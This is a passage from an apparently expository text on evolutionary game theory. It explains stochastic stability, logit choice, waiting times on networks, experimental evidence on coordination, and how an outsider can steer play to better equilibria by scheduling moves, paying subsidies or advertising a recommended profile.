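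- the *radius* is the smallest number of mistakes that takes players out of the basin;
- the *coradius* is the number of mistakes that players need to reach the equilibrium from the worst starting point.

If an equilibrium's radius exceeds its coradius, it is the only stochastically stable one. All-hare meets this condition, with a radius of 15 and a coradius of 5.

The test can fail when players have to pass through other equilibria on the way. Suppose a society can have convention A, B or C, and moves between neighbouring conventions have these costs:

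| Move | Mistakes |
|---|---|
| A to B | 3 |
| B to C | 3 |
| C to B | 4 |
| B to A | 5 |

C has a radius of 4, but reaching it from A takes 6 mistakes, so the simple test is inconclusive. The 6 mistakes don't have to happen close together, though. After the first three, the society can stay at B until the next three happen, however long that takes.

Ellison's *modified coradius* allows for this by subtracting the radius of every equilibrium where players can stop on the way. B's radius is 3, so C's modified coradius is $6-3=3$. This is less than C's radius, so C is stochastically stable. The tree costs confirm this, since C's is the lowest at 6, compared with 7 for B and 9 for A. The modified coradius also bounds the time needed to reach C. Starting from A, the society reaches C in a time of order $\varepsilon^{-3}$, whereas waiting for 6 mistakes in close succession would take a time of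 order $\varepsilon^{-6}$.

### When costly mistakes are rarer

A hunter who abandons the stag while everyone else hunts it loses 1, but a hunter who goes after a stag alone loses 3. *Logit choice* makes the second mistake less likely. A player who revises chooses action $s_i$ with probability

$$\frac{e^{\beta u_i(s_i, a_{-i})}}{\sum_{b_i} e^{\beta u_i(b_i, a_{-i})}},$$

where a larger $\beta$ means fewer mistakes. At $\beta = 2$, for instance, a hunter makes the first mistake in about 12% of revisions and the second in about 0.25%.

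In a game with an exact potential $\Phi$, if players update one at a time by logit choice, the long-run share of time spent at profile $a$ is proportional to $e^{\beta\Phi(a)}$. *Metastability of Asymptotically Well-Behaved Potential Games* (2012) states this result with costs in place of payoffs.

To see why, take two profiles $a$ and $b$ that differ only in player $i$'s action. The denominator above is the same at both because it depends only on the other players' actions. Moving from $a$ to $b$ is therefore $e^{\beta(u_i(b)-u_i(a))} = e^{\beta(\Phi(b)-\Phi(a))}$ times as likely as moving back. If play spends that many times as long at $b$ as at $a$, moves in the two directions are equally frequent. This holds for every such pair, so the distribution does not change.

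As $\beta$ grows, play concentrates on the profiles with the highest potential. Best-response play can stop at any equilibrium, even one with a low potential, but players who make logit mistakes eventually leave it. *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (2021) uses this concentration to predict the long-run outcome on a network without simulating moves. For the 20 hunters, the potential is 20 higher at all-hare than at all-stag, so logit choice also selects hare.

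Logit choice and equally likely mistakes can select different equilibria. *An Experimental Investigation of Stochastic Adjustment Dynamics* (Lim and Neary, 2016) describes a game in which 20 people choose between $a$ and $b$ and earn the average of their payoffs from meeting the other 19. Fifteen of them earn 0.58 for a match on $a$ and 0.42 for a match on $b$. The other five earn 0.20 and 0.80, respectively. If everyone revises each round and all mistakes are equally likely, the state in which everyone chooses $a$ is stochastically stable. Logit choice selects $b$ because the probability of a mistake depends on how much payoff it loses, and the five strongly prefer $b$.

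The revision order matters too, as *The price of anarchy and stability in general noisy best-response dynamics* (2015) explains. Even in a potential game, profiles that are not equilibria can be stochastically stable under logit choice if several players revise together. Suppose two people each get 1 for matching and 0 otherwise, and both revise at every step. Without mistakes, a matched pair stays matched, while a mismatched pair swaps actions and stays mismatched. In either case, this changes only when exactly one person makes a mistake, so the two situations are equally persistent and the pair spends half its time mismatched, however rare mistakes are.

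However, the result for one-at-a-time moves doesn't require an exact potential. Candogan and colleagues show that in a game close to a potential game, all stochastically stable profiles are approximate equilibria.

### How long is the wait?

The same step-by-step probabilities give the average number of revisions before the 20 hunters leave an equilibrium. The table shows this average, counting revisions until best responses alone would be certain to take the hunters to the other equilibrium.

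| Share of revisions that are mistakes | To leave all-stag | To leave all-hare |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | about 280 | about 650 billion |
| 1% | about 4 million | about $4 \times 10^{26}$ |

If each hunter revises once a day and errs 10% of the time, the equilibrium in which everyone hunts stag lasts about two weeks, and the one in which everyone hunts hare lasts about 90 million years. If hunters err only 1% of the time, even the stag equilibrium lasts more than 500 years. These times grow exponentially with the number of hunters, because the number of mistakes needed to leave an equilibrium is a fixed share of the group.

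A prediction about the limit of rare mistakes may therefore be of little use for any period that matters to people. Ellison (1993), in *Learning, Local Interaction, and Coordination*, made this objection early and concluded that when everyone in a large population meets everyone else, history largely determines what they do. When people interact with only a few neighbours, mistakes may determine the outcome much sooner.

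If the same 20 hunters stand in a circle and each plays only with the two next to them, one neighbour who hunts hare is enough to make hare the better choice, since stag then gives 2 on average. If everyone hunts stag and one hunter switches to hare by mistake, that hunter wants to switch back, and both neighbours want to switch to hare. With probability two thirds, one of the neighbours moves first. The two adjacent hare hunters then keep each other at hare, and hare spreads round the circle as it does on Morris's infinite line.

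If 1% of revisions are mistakes, a pair like this forms after about 160 revisions, whereas the fully mixed group takes 4 million to leave all-stag. A larger circle needs more revisions in total but fewer per hunter, because anyone's mistake can start the change. Moving from all-hare to all-stag is still hard, because a hunter in the circle wants to hunt stag only if both neighbours do. It takes 10 mistakes, one by every second hunter.

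Mistakes can also spread a convention further than best responses alone would. On a square grid where a player adopts a new action once two of their four neighbours have it, a rectangle of adopters can't grow by best responses. But if one player beside the rectangle adopts by mistake, the next player along that side has two adopting neighbours and switches, and the switching continues along the side until the rectangle has gained a row. Mistakes can also shrink the rectangle. Montanari and Saberi (2008), in *Convergence to Equilibrium in Local Interaction Games and Ising Models*, explain that if the new action is risk-dominant, growth outpaces shrinkage once the rectangle exceeds a certain size, which doesn't depend on the size of the grid.

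Under logit choice, how quickly a network changes depends on the losses players incur along the way. Suppose players switch to the risk-dominant action one after another. Those who switch early lose by it and those who switch late gain, so the running total of losses rises to a peak and then falls. Some orders of switching give a lower peak than others. For large $\beta$, the time the network takes to switch grows exponentially in $\beta$ times the lowest possible peak, calculated for the part of the network that takes longest to switch.

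For hunters in a circle, the peak is 1 for any number of hunters, because only the first to stop hunting the stag loses anything. In a fully mixed group, the peak is about 2.9 for 20 hunters and about 25 for 200.

If the advantage of the risk-dominant action isn't too large, Montanari and Saberi find that the peak grows with the number of players $n$ as follows:

| Network | Growth of the peak |
|---|---|
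| Only short links, in a space of any fixed dimension | none |
| A grid with extra random links, mostly to nearby players | at least of order $\log n / \log\log n$ |
| A grid with extra random links, many of them long | at least proportional to $n$ |
| Random links, the same number for everyone | at least proportional to $n$ |

These results show that two networks can have the same number of links per player and very different waits, so the number of neighbours does not determine the wait, although Ellison's comparison could suggest that it does. Change is slow where players form large groups with many links among themselves and few to outsiders, much like the cohesive groups that block Morris's contagion. In the second network, small, tightly linked groups of about $\log n$ players change last.

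Morris's contagion threshold also helps predict which convention is stochastically stable. Opolot's *On the relationship between p-dominance and stochastic stability in network games* considers finite networks where influence can travel from any player to any other and the two most distant players are at least seven links apart. Suppose an action is a best response whenever at least a share $p$ of a player's neighbours use it. If the contagion threshold is at least $p$, that action is the only stochastically stable convention.

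Large mixed groups can also change quickly if mistakes are not too rare. Under logit choice, each hunter who leaves the stag means the others lose less by leaving, so more of them do it by mistake. With the stag hunt's payoffs, if hunters at all-stag err in more than about 2.7% of revisions, this process sustains itself until most of the group hunts hare, and the time it takes doesn't grow exponentially with the group's size. If mistakes are rarer, the share of hare hunters levels off at a few per cent, and the wait for most of the group to switch again grows exponentially with its size. Kreindler and Young studied this effect in 2013.

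### Can mistakes select any equilibrium?

All these predictions depend on the assumptions about mistakes. Bergin and Lipman (1996), in *Evolution with State-Dependent Mutations*, object that a uniform mistake rate makes little sense if mistakes represent experiments. People who already earn the highest payoff in the game have less reason to experiment than people stuck in an inferior convention.

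In one coordination game, two players get 8 each if both choose action 1 and 6 each if both choose action 2. If they differ, the one who chose action 1 gets 0 and the other gets 4. In a large population, action 1 is better only if more than three fifths of the others use it. The population therefore leaves the convention of action 1 if two fifths of its members make mistakes, but it takes mistakes by three fifths to leave the convention of action 2. With a uniform mistake rate, this favors action 2 in the long run.

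Now suppose that players near the better convention, action 1, make mistakes at the lower rate $\varepsilon^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha > 1$, while the rest still make them at rate $\varepsilon$. With $N$ players, the chance of leaving action 1 is then of order $\varepsilon^{0.4\alpha N}$, and the chance of leaving action 2 is of order $\varepsilon^{0.6N}$. If $\alpha$ is above 1.5, players are less likely to leave action 1 than action 2, so action 1 becomes stochastically stable.

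Bergin and Lipman prove that, for any division of long-run time among the outcomes where play could settle without mistakes, some set of mistake rates produces long-run behaviour as close to that division as we like. Each state has its own mistake rate, and all the rates go to zero. Without an assumption about how the rates differ between states, mistakes therefore rule out none of these outcomes.

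The mistake rates must differ greatly, though. If the rate in each state is a fixed multiple of a common $\varepsilon$, the stochastically stable states in the standard models stay the same. To reverse the result for the 20 hunters, $\alpha$ must be above 3, because 5 mistakes at all-stag must become less likely than 15 at all-hare. If hare hunters err 1% of the time, stag hunters would have to err less than once in a million revisions.

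Bergin and Lipman conclude that economists need a theory of why people make mistakes. Logit choice is one candidate, and it still selects hare. Norman reports that several models with varying mistake rates also select the risk-dominant equilibrium in two-action games. He also reports Blume's finding that the standard results hold for a large class of mistakes that satisfy a symmetry condition. When mistake rates vary, counting mistakes no longer identifies the most likely path out of an equilibrium. Norman's method instead sets each move's length to minus the logarithm of its probability, so that the most likely path is the shortest one, which a standard algorithm finds quickly.

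### What people do in the laboratory

Experiments can show how often people best-respond, and whether their deviations look like independent mistakes, logit choice or something else.

The classic experiments on coordination are the *minimum-effort games* of Van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990). In groups of 14 to 16, each person chose an effort from 1 to 7. Each earned a fixed amount plus 20 cents for each unit of the group's lowest effort, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own. Any effort level is an equilibrium if everyone chooses it, and everyone earns the most at 7. Within ten rounds, the lowest effort fell to 1 in every large group, while most pairs who stayed together settled at 7.

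Counting mistakes explains why large groups fall to low effort. One person's mistake gives everyone else a reason to lower their effort, but nobody has a reason to raise theirs until all the others have. The potential leads to the same conclusion. If each unit of effort costs a member a fraction $c$ of what they earn from each unit of the group's minimum effort, the potential is the minimum effort minus $c$ times the sum of all efforts. It is highest when everyone makes full effort if the group has fewer than $1/c$ members, and when everyone makes the lowest effort if it has more. In the experiment $c$ was one half, so any group larger than a pair should fall to the lowest effort. But as Lim and Neary point out, all the standard models predict low effort in large groups, so this result can't show which of them is right.

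They designed their own experiment to tell the models apart. In each of twelve sessions in Hong Kong, 20 students played 200 rounds of a game like the one above with groups of 15 and 5. One group preferred $a$ and the other preferred $b$. The group sizes and the strength of the preferences varied between three versions of the game. After each round, the students saw their own earnings and how many people had chosen each action.

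More than 92% of choices were best responses to the previous round, but the students still left equilibria often. The population moved from one equilibrium's basin to another's between 5 and 27 times per session, which could not have happened without deviations.

These deviations depended on students' previous choices and their preferences, so they were not independent mistakes. In the version with the most deviations, students deviated 10.8% of the time, and nine had to deviate to leave the equilibrium where everyone chooses $b$. If 20 people deviate independently at that rate, nine or more do so in the same round only about once in 9,000 rounds. But students who had just deviated did so again in the next round about half the time, compared with 3 to 4% of the time for those who had best-responded, so deviations could build up. In the same version, when $a$ was everyone's best response,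 students who preferred $b$ deviated 21% of the time, compared with 2% for the other group. In surveys afterwards, some students said they had deviated to show others they were unhappy with the current outcome.

The logit model doesn't fit these choices either. It implies that people deviate less when the best response has a higher payoff, and more when the alternative does. No single session showed both effects. Across all sessions, students deviated less when the best response had a higher payoff, but the payoff from deviating made no clear difference. This is close to Bergin and Lipman's guess that people experiment less when they are doing well. The deviation rate also fell over the rounds.

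In the version with groups of 15 and 5, the students ended up at $a$. The assumption that all mistakes are equally likely predicts this outcome, but logit choice does not. This is only weak evidence for that assumption, because stochastic stability describes play over an unlimited number of rounds.

In *A behavioral study of “noise” in coordination games*, Mäs and Nax (2016) had people play a similar game on a network and found an even higher share of best responses, 96%. People did deviate less often when deviating lowered their payoff more, as logit choice implies. They also found little sign that deviations cluster in time, though some people deviated more than others.

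Differences between the two designs may explain part of the disagreement. Mäs and Nax's participants knew neither the network nor the other players' payoffs, so they had less reason to think a signal would work. Lim and Neary also argue that their game tests the effect of payoffs more thoroughly, because it has 80 payoff levels, while half of Mäs and Nax's network treatments had only six.

High rates of best response may depend on such simple, repeated settings, where people can see what others have just done. Wolff and Folli (2024) note that when experimenters ask people what they expect others to do, their choices usually fit these expectations less often than plausible error rates would imply. In their experiments, people who were less certain of their stated beliefs more often chose actions that didn't fit them. Frydman and Nunnari (2025), in *Coordination with Cognitive Noise*, find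 that mistakes also depend on context. People coordinated more often when their payoffs came from a narrower range, and Frydman and Nunnari attribute nearly half of the variability in behaviour to limits on how precisely people process the payoffs. Neither a fixed mistake rate nor logit choice with a fixed $\beta$ allows for this effect of the payoff range.

A convention can also fall when a few people refuse to follow it. Centola and colleagues (2018) put people in online groups of 20 to 30 and rewarded pairs for giving the same name to a person in a picture, until each group settled on one name. They then added participants instructed to always use a different name. The old name survived when these participants made up less than about a quarter of the group, and the new one took over when there were more of them.

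If everyone responded to the whole group's current behaviour, a committed quarter would not be enough to tip the group, because the two names were equally good and a best response would follow the majority. But people in the experiment met one partner at a time and could remember only some recent meetings, much like the players in Young's model, who respond to small samples. Some would by chance meet several members of the minority in a row and switch, which made others more likely to meet several people in a row who used the minority's name. The committed participants never switched back, so their deviations, unlike the mistakes in the models above, did not have to happen again each time the group failed to tip.

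## Can an outsider steer play to a better equilibrium?

Suppose ten travellers need a van from the airport to their hotel. One company charges $10 for a van and another charges $95, and the passengers in a van split its price equally. If all ten take the cheap van, each pays $1. If all ten take the expensive one, each pays $9.50, and nobody gains by switching alone, because a lone passenger in the cheap van would pay the full $10. Balcan, Blum and Mansour (2013), in *Circumventing the Price of Anarchy*, use a similar example to illustrate games whose equilibria differ greatly in cost.

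With costs instead of payoffs, the price of anarchy is the worst equilibrium's total cost divided by the lowest possible total, which is 9.5 here. The *price of stability* is the same ratio for the best equilibrium, which is 1 here. An outsider who eventually leaves the players to settle on their own can't do better than the best equilibrium, so the gap between the two ratios limits how much steering can achieve.

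In a general *cost-sharing game*, each of $n$ players needs a route between two points of a network, and the users of each link split its fixed cost. The price of anarchy can be as high as $n$, but the price of stability is at most

$$H(n) = 1 + \tfrac12 + \tfrac13 + \dots + \tfrac1n,$$

which is about 5.2 for 100 players. This follows from Rosenthal's potential. A link that costs $c$ and has $x$ users adds $c(1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1x)$ to the potential, which is at least $c$ and at most $H(n)c$. The potential of any profile therefore lies between its total cost and $H(n)$ times its total cost. If players start at the cheapest profile and best-respond, the potential falls, so they reach an equilibrium that costs at most $H(n)$ times as much as the start.

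Players can do much worse from other starts. In another example by Balcan and colleagues, $n$ commuters can each drive at a cost of 1 or share a bus that costs $k$ in total, where $k$ is between 1 and $n$. If everyone starts on the bus, they stay and pay $k$ between them. If they arrive one at a time, each drives because riding the bus alone would cost $k$, and the total is $n$. *Timing Matters* (2016) finds that arrivals and departures can also lead to a very inefficient equilibrium in broadcast games, a class of network games, if players make no improving moves in between.

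Random mistakes may take too long to help. Balcan and colleagues consider a version where each commuter has many cars to choose from and $k$ is about $\log n$. If players are never more likely to choose a worse action than a better one, the average time before enough of them are on the bus grows faster than any fixed power of $n$.

### Choosing who moves next

Suppose a third company charges $100 for a van. One traveller is in that van, the other nine share the $95 van at $10.56 each, and the $10 van is empty.

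- If the lone traveller moves first, they join the other nine, because $9.50 is less than the $10 they would pay alone in the cheap van. Nobody then wants to move, and the total is $95.
- If one of the nine moves first, they take the cheap van and save 56 cents. Everyone else follows, and the total is $10.

In *The Efficiency of Best-Response Dynamics*, Feldman, Snappir and Tamir (2020) study an outsider who chooses which player moves next, but not what that player does. In their games every order leads to an equilibrium, unlike in the games where Apt and Simon's scheduler has to prevent endless cycling. They compare the worst equilibrium that a rule for choosing the mover can lead to with the best one reachable from the same start. The rule's *inefficiency* is the largest ratio between the two over all starts, which is at least 1 and at most the price of anarchy.

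Under the *Max-Cost* rule, the outsider picks the player with the highest current cost among those who could improve. In the example above, this is the lone traveller, and the rule's inefficiency can be as high as $n$. Under *Min-Path*, the outsider picks the player whose best response is the route with the lowest total price. In the example, this is one of the nine. *Min-Path* always leads to the best reachable equilibrium when all players have the same origin and destination.

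Everyone ends up on the first mover's new route, so the outsider's only real decision is who moves first. To see why, suppose player 1 moves to route $p$ and player 2 then prefers another route $q$. Sharing lowers the cost, so player 2 could join $p$ for less than player 1 pays there. If $q$ is even cheaper for player 2, it would have been cheaper for player 1 too, which contradicts player 1's move being a best response.

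Min-Path can fail when players have different destinations. In one of Feldman and colleagues' examples, ten players start at the same point and travel along a line of ten stages, with player 1 leaving after one stage and player 10 after all ten. Player 1's best response is a single link that costs 9, while player 10's is a series of ten links that cost just over 1 each. Min-Path lets player 1 move first because its path costs less, and everyone then uses the expensive link on the first stage. Much the same happens on later stages, and the total cost comes to about 46, compared with about 10 if player 10 had moved first.

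| Game | What choosing the mover can achieve |
|---|---|
| Cost sharing, same origin and destination | Min-Path leads to the best reachable equilibrium |
| Cost sharing along a line, same origin | A fast algorithm finds the best order |
| Cost sharing on any network | Guaranteeing an inefficiency below order $n$ is NP-hard |
| Cost sharing on parallel links, unequal shares | Guaranteeing an inefficiency of 3/2 or less is NP-hard |
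| Jobs of different lengths on $m$ identical machines | No local rule beats the price of anarchy, $2m/(m+1)$ |
| Equal jobs on machines with a start-up cost | A local rule leads to the best reachable equilibrium |

A *local* rule picks players using only a short description of each, such as their cost before and after a best response. If it ranks one description above another in one game, it must do so in every game. Feldman and colleagues give pairs of games that contain the same two descriptions. To reach a good equilibrium, the outsider has to pick the player with the first description in one game and the player with the second in the other, so every local rule fails in at least one of them.

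In the last row, each job's cost is the number of jobs on its machine plus an equal share of the start-up cost. The best equilibrium keeps as many machines running as possible. The outsider therefore lets jobs leave the busiest machine if that machine is above the ideal load and its jobs would benefit from leaving. Otherwise, the outsider lets jobs leave the least busy machine.

In the hardness proof for general networks, several players each have a number. The outsider must find a group of them whose numbers add up to exactly half the total, and let that group move before two key players do. Finding such a group is NP-hard. If the outsider succeeds, the final cost stays below 6 for any number of players; otherwise it grows in proportion to $n$.

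An outsider who uses Min-Path needs to know what each player would do next. To use the algorithm for a line, the outsider also needs to know everyone's current route and destination. Once the players reach an equilibrium, the outsider can stop controlling the order in which they move.

Feldman and colleagues assume that players consider only their next move. If players anticipate the order of moves, they may refuse a turn. In the battle of the sexes, suppose the two people are at different events, each at their own favourite. Whoever moves gives up their favourite, so a player who expects the other to move next would rather wait.

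### Paying for moves

Choosing the order can't get players out of a strict equilibrium, but a payment can. Suppose four commuters each drive at a cost of 1, and a shared bus would cost 1.8. The first passenger would pay 1.8, so nobody switches. If an outsider pays one commuter 0.8 to take the bus (or slightly more, so that they strictly gain), best responses do the rest:

| Passengers | Cost to each passenger | Total cost to all four |
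|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 4 |
| 1 | 1.8 | 4.8 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| 4 | 0.45 | 1.8 |

The second commuter joins because 0.9 is less than 1, and the other two follow. A single payment of 0.8 moves the players from an equilibrium that costs 4 to one that costs 1.8.

This assumes that someone else moves next. If the next mover is chosen at random, the first passenger has a one in four chance of being chosen and would go back to driving unless paid another 0.8. The average cost is then $0.8/0.75 \approx 1.07$. The outsider can stop paying once the second commuter has joined.

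If the bus is more expensive, more passengers need a subsidy to switch. At a price of 3.5, the first three need subsidies of 2.5, 0.75 and 0.17, and the fourth joins without one. The total, about 3.42, is how much Rosenthal's potential rises before it starts to fall. Under logit choice, the same rise determines how long players take to leave the equilibrium by mistake.

Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Cost Minimization for Equilibrium Transition*, look for the cheapest way to pay players to move from one given equilibrium to another. One row player, such as a monopoly supplier, plays the same two-player game with each of $k$ column players, such as its customers. All of them move simultaneously in each round. To get player $i$ to choose $b_i$ when the others have just played $a_{-i}$, the mediator pays the difference from a best response:

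$$\max_{c_i} u_i(c_i, a_{-i}) - u_i(b_i, a_{-i}).$$

In the stag hunt, moving from hare-hare to stag-stag costs 6 in this model. The mediator can pay each hunter 3 to switch at the same time. Or the mediator can pay 3 for player 1 to switch first and another 3 for player 1 to keep hunting stag in the next round, while player 2 switches without a payment. If the hunters moved one at a time and player 2 went second, the cost would be 3.

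This doubling holds in general. The payment the column players need in one round depends on the row player's action in the previous round, and vice versa. The payments therefore form two separate chains, one starting with the row player's first action and the other with the column players' first actions. The cheapest plan costs exactly twice as much as the cheapest single chain. The mediator achieves this cost by changing only one side's actions in each round and paying the other side to keep its actions the same.

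We can find the cheapest plan by treating profiles as points on a map and payments as distances, then finding the shortest route. This is practical if there are few column players or if they have few actions. In the second case, the mediator only needs to know how many column players choose each action. With ten column players and three actions, this reduces 59,049 combinations to 66.

If both numbers can be large, even deciding whether the transition is free is NP-complete. Leaving a strict equilibrium always requires a payment, so a free transition requires indifferent players. In Huang and colleagues' proof, each column player can choose among several equally good actions, and each action represents a set of three items. The row player moves towards the new equilibrium without a payment only if the chosen sets contain every item exactly once. If two sets overlap, the row player does better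 with another action.

This also rules out any fast method that always finds a plan within a fixed multiple of the minimum cost, unless P = NP, because a multiple of zero is still zero. But Huang and colleagues give a fast method whose extra cost has a limit that depends only on the payoff tables and doesn't grow with the number of column players. This is useful when a government wants millions of drivers to choose between a few kinds of car. A computer can also quickly find the cheapest plan in another special case, where a supplier and its customers choose places along a line and want to be close to each other.

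The mediator in this model needs to know all payoffs and the players' current actions. The new equilibrium lasts after the payments end, as long as indifferent players don't switch to other actions.

Huang and colleagues don't model players who anticipate the payments. Anticipation could make the transition cheaper or more expensive. In the example with a bus that costs 1.8, suppose the first passenger expects the others to join one per day. That passenger loses 0.8 on the first day, then gains 0.1, 0.4 and 0.55, and so is ahead by the fourth day without any payment. But the passenger would do better if someone else went first, and a commuter who expects a subsidy has a reason to wait for it.

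An outsider who can make credible promises may not have to pay anything. Huang and colleagues contrast their problem with one introduced by Monderer and Tennenholtz in 2004, in which a reliable outsider offers payments for a single round of play. For example, the outsider could promise that no passenger will pay more than 0.95 for the bus. Each commuter is then better off taking the bus than driving, whatever the others do. If all four take it at once, each pays only 0.45, so the outsider owes nothing.

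### Advertising a good profile

An outsider might also recommend a profile publicly and hope that enough people try it. *Improved Equilibria via Public Service Advertising*, an earlier paper by Balcan, Blum and Mansour, models such a campaign in four steps:

1. The outsider recommends an action to every player.
2. Each player independently follows the recommendation with probability $\alpha$.
3. The followers keep to it while the others settle at an equilibrium among themselves.
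4. The campaign ends, and everyone best-responds until they reach an equilibrium.

The share of followers needed depends on the game:

| Game | Share of followers needed | Final cost |
|---|---|---|
| Cost sharing | Any fixed share above 0 | On average, at most of order $(\log n)/\alpha$ times the minimum |
| Matching neighbours, if everyone has many | More than half | The minimum, with high probability |
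| Matching some neighbours and differing from others, if everyone has many | More than half | At most a constant times the minimum, with high probability |
| Scheduling jobs that run at different speeds on different machines | No share below 1 is enough in general | Can be any multiple of the minimum |

In cost-sharing games, a few followers make the recommended routes cheap for everyone else. Suppose 100 commuters all drive, and a bus costs 5 in total, split equally among its riders. If five or more commuters follow the campaign, the next passenger pays at most 5/6, which is less than the cost of driving, so everyone joins. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the probability that at least five follow is about 98%. The followers stay on the bus after the campaign because each then pays only 0.05.

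The general proof uses the same idea. If $m$ players would use a link in the recommended profile, about $\alpha m$ of them follow the recommendation. A player who hasn't followed it could therefore use the link for about $1/(\alpha m)$ of its cost. Balcan and colleagues show that the average total cost at the end of step 3 is at most $3/\alpha$ times the minimum. The potential is at most $H(n)$ times this total, and it never rises in step 4. With a million players and $\alpha = 0.1$, the average final cost is at most about 430 times the minimum, compared with a price of anarchy of a million.

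*Near Optimality in Covering and Packing Games by Exposing Global Information* (2011) applies the model to games such as deciding which sensors to switch on. Suppose each of 5 central sensors shares one area with each of 95 outer ones. A sensor's penalty is 5 if it is on. If it is off, its penalty is 1 for each of its areas left uncovered. Either group can cover every area by itself, so play can get stuck with the 95 outer sensors on. But if even one central sensor switches on in response to a campaign for the better equilibrium, an outer sensor that switches off leaves at most four areas uncovered, which is a smaller penalty than the 5 for staying on. The outer sensors then switch off, and the remaining central ones switch on.

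When players want to match their neighbours, a small share of followers may not be enough to move play to a better equilibrium. Suppose two countries use different units of measurement, and people deal mostly with their compatriots. If a campaign promotes one country's system and less than half the population follows it, most people in the other country still have a majority of neighbours who use their old system. They don't switch, and the followers go back when the campaign ends. The two countries are like the cohesive groups that block Morris's contagion.

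If more than half of the players follow and everyone has enough neighbours, then almost certainly most of each player's neighbours are followers, and everyone switches. With 1,000 players and $\alpha = 0.75$, the proof requires at least 111 neighbours per player, which keeps the chance of failure to at most 1 in 1,000. If players have only a few neighbours, some small groups may contain no followers.

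An outsider who can choose the followers needs fewer of them. If everyone has an odd number of neighbours, half the players are enough. The outsider can find them by taking any equilibrium of the game in which everyone wants to differ from their neighbours instead, and recruiting the smaller side. This works because each player on the larger side has most of their neighbours on the smaller side. If some players have an even number of neighbours, some group of at most 23/27 of the players (about 85%) is always enough.

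Steering can work much less well in scheduling games. Suppose each job runs almost instantly on its own machine but takes an hour on any other. The jobs start in swapped pairs, each on its partner's machine. If both owners in a pair ignore the campaign, neither gains by moving alone, because whoever moved would share a machine with the partner's slow job. With 1,000 jobs and $\alpha = 0.9$, the probability that at least one pair stays swapped is over 99%, in which case the longest delay is still an hour. Most jobs do finish quickly, though, so the result is better if we measure the typical delay instead.

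The outsider needs to know a good profile to recommend, but not where the players start, because the same recommendation works from any start. Finding the best profile can be NP-hard, but in a cost-sharing game the outsider can recommend any profile, and the guarantee is then relative to that profile's cost.

Balcan and colleagues also let players decide whether to keep following the recommendation. In one version, players choose at random between the recommendation and a best response for a while, then commit to one of them. In another, they gradually adjust how often they follow the recommendation. In cost-sharing games with enough players for each pair of endpoints, both versions lead to low costs with high probability. In games where players want to match their neighbours, both lead to the best outcome if players follow the recommendation more than half the time at first, and if they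 experiment for long enough in the first version or adjust slowly enough in the second. This holds even if some players have few neighbours.

These players learn from experience but don't anticipate what others will do. If the 100 commuters did anticipate each other's choices, each would gain by taking the bus as soon as they expected at least five others to take it. But someone who expects fewer than five others to take the bus has no reason to take it, so a campaign may fail because people expect it to.
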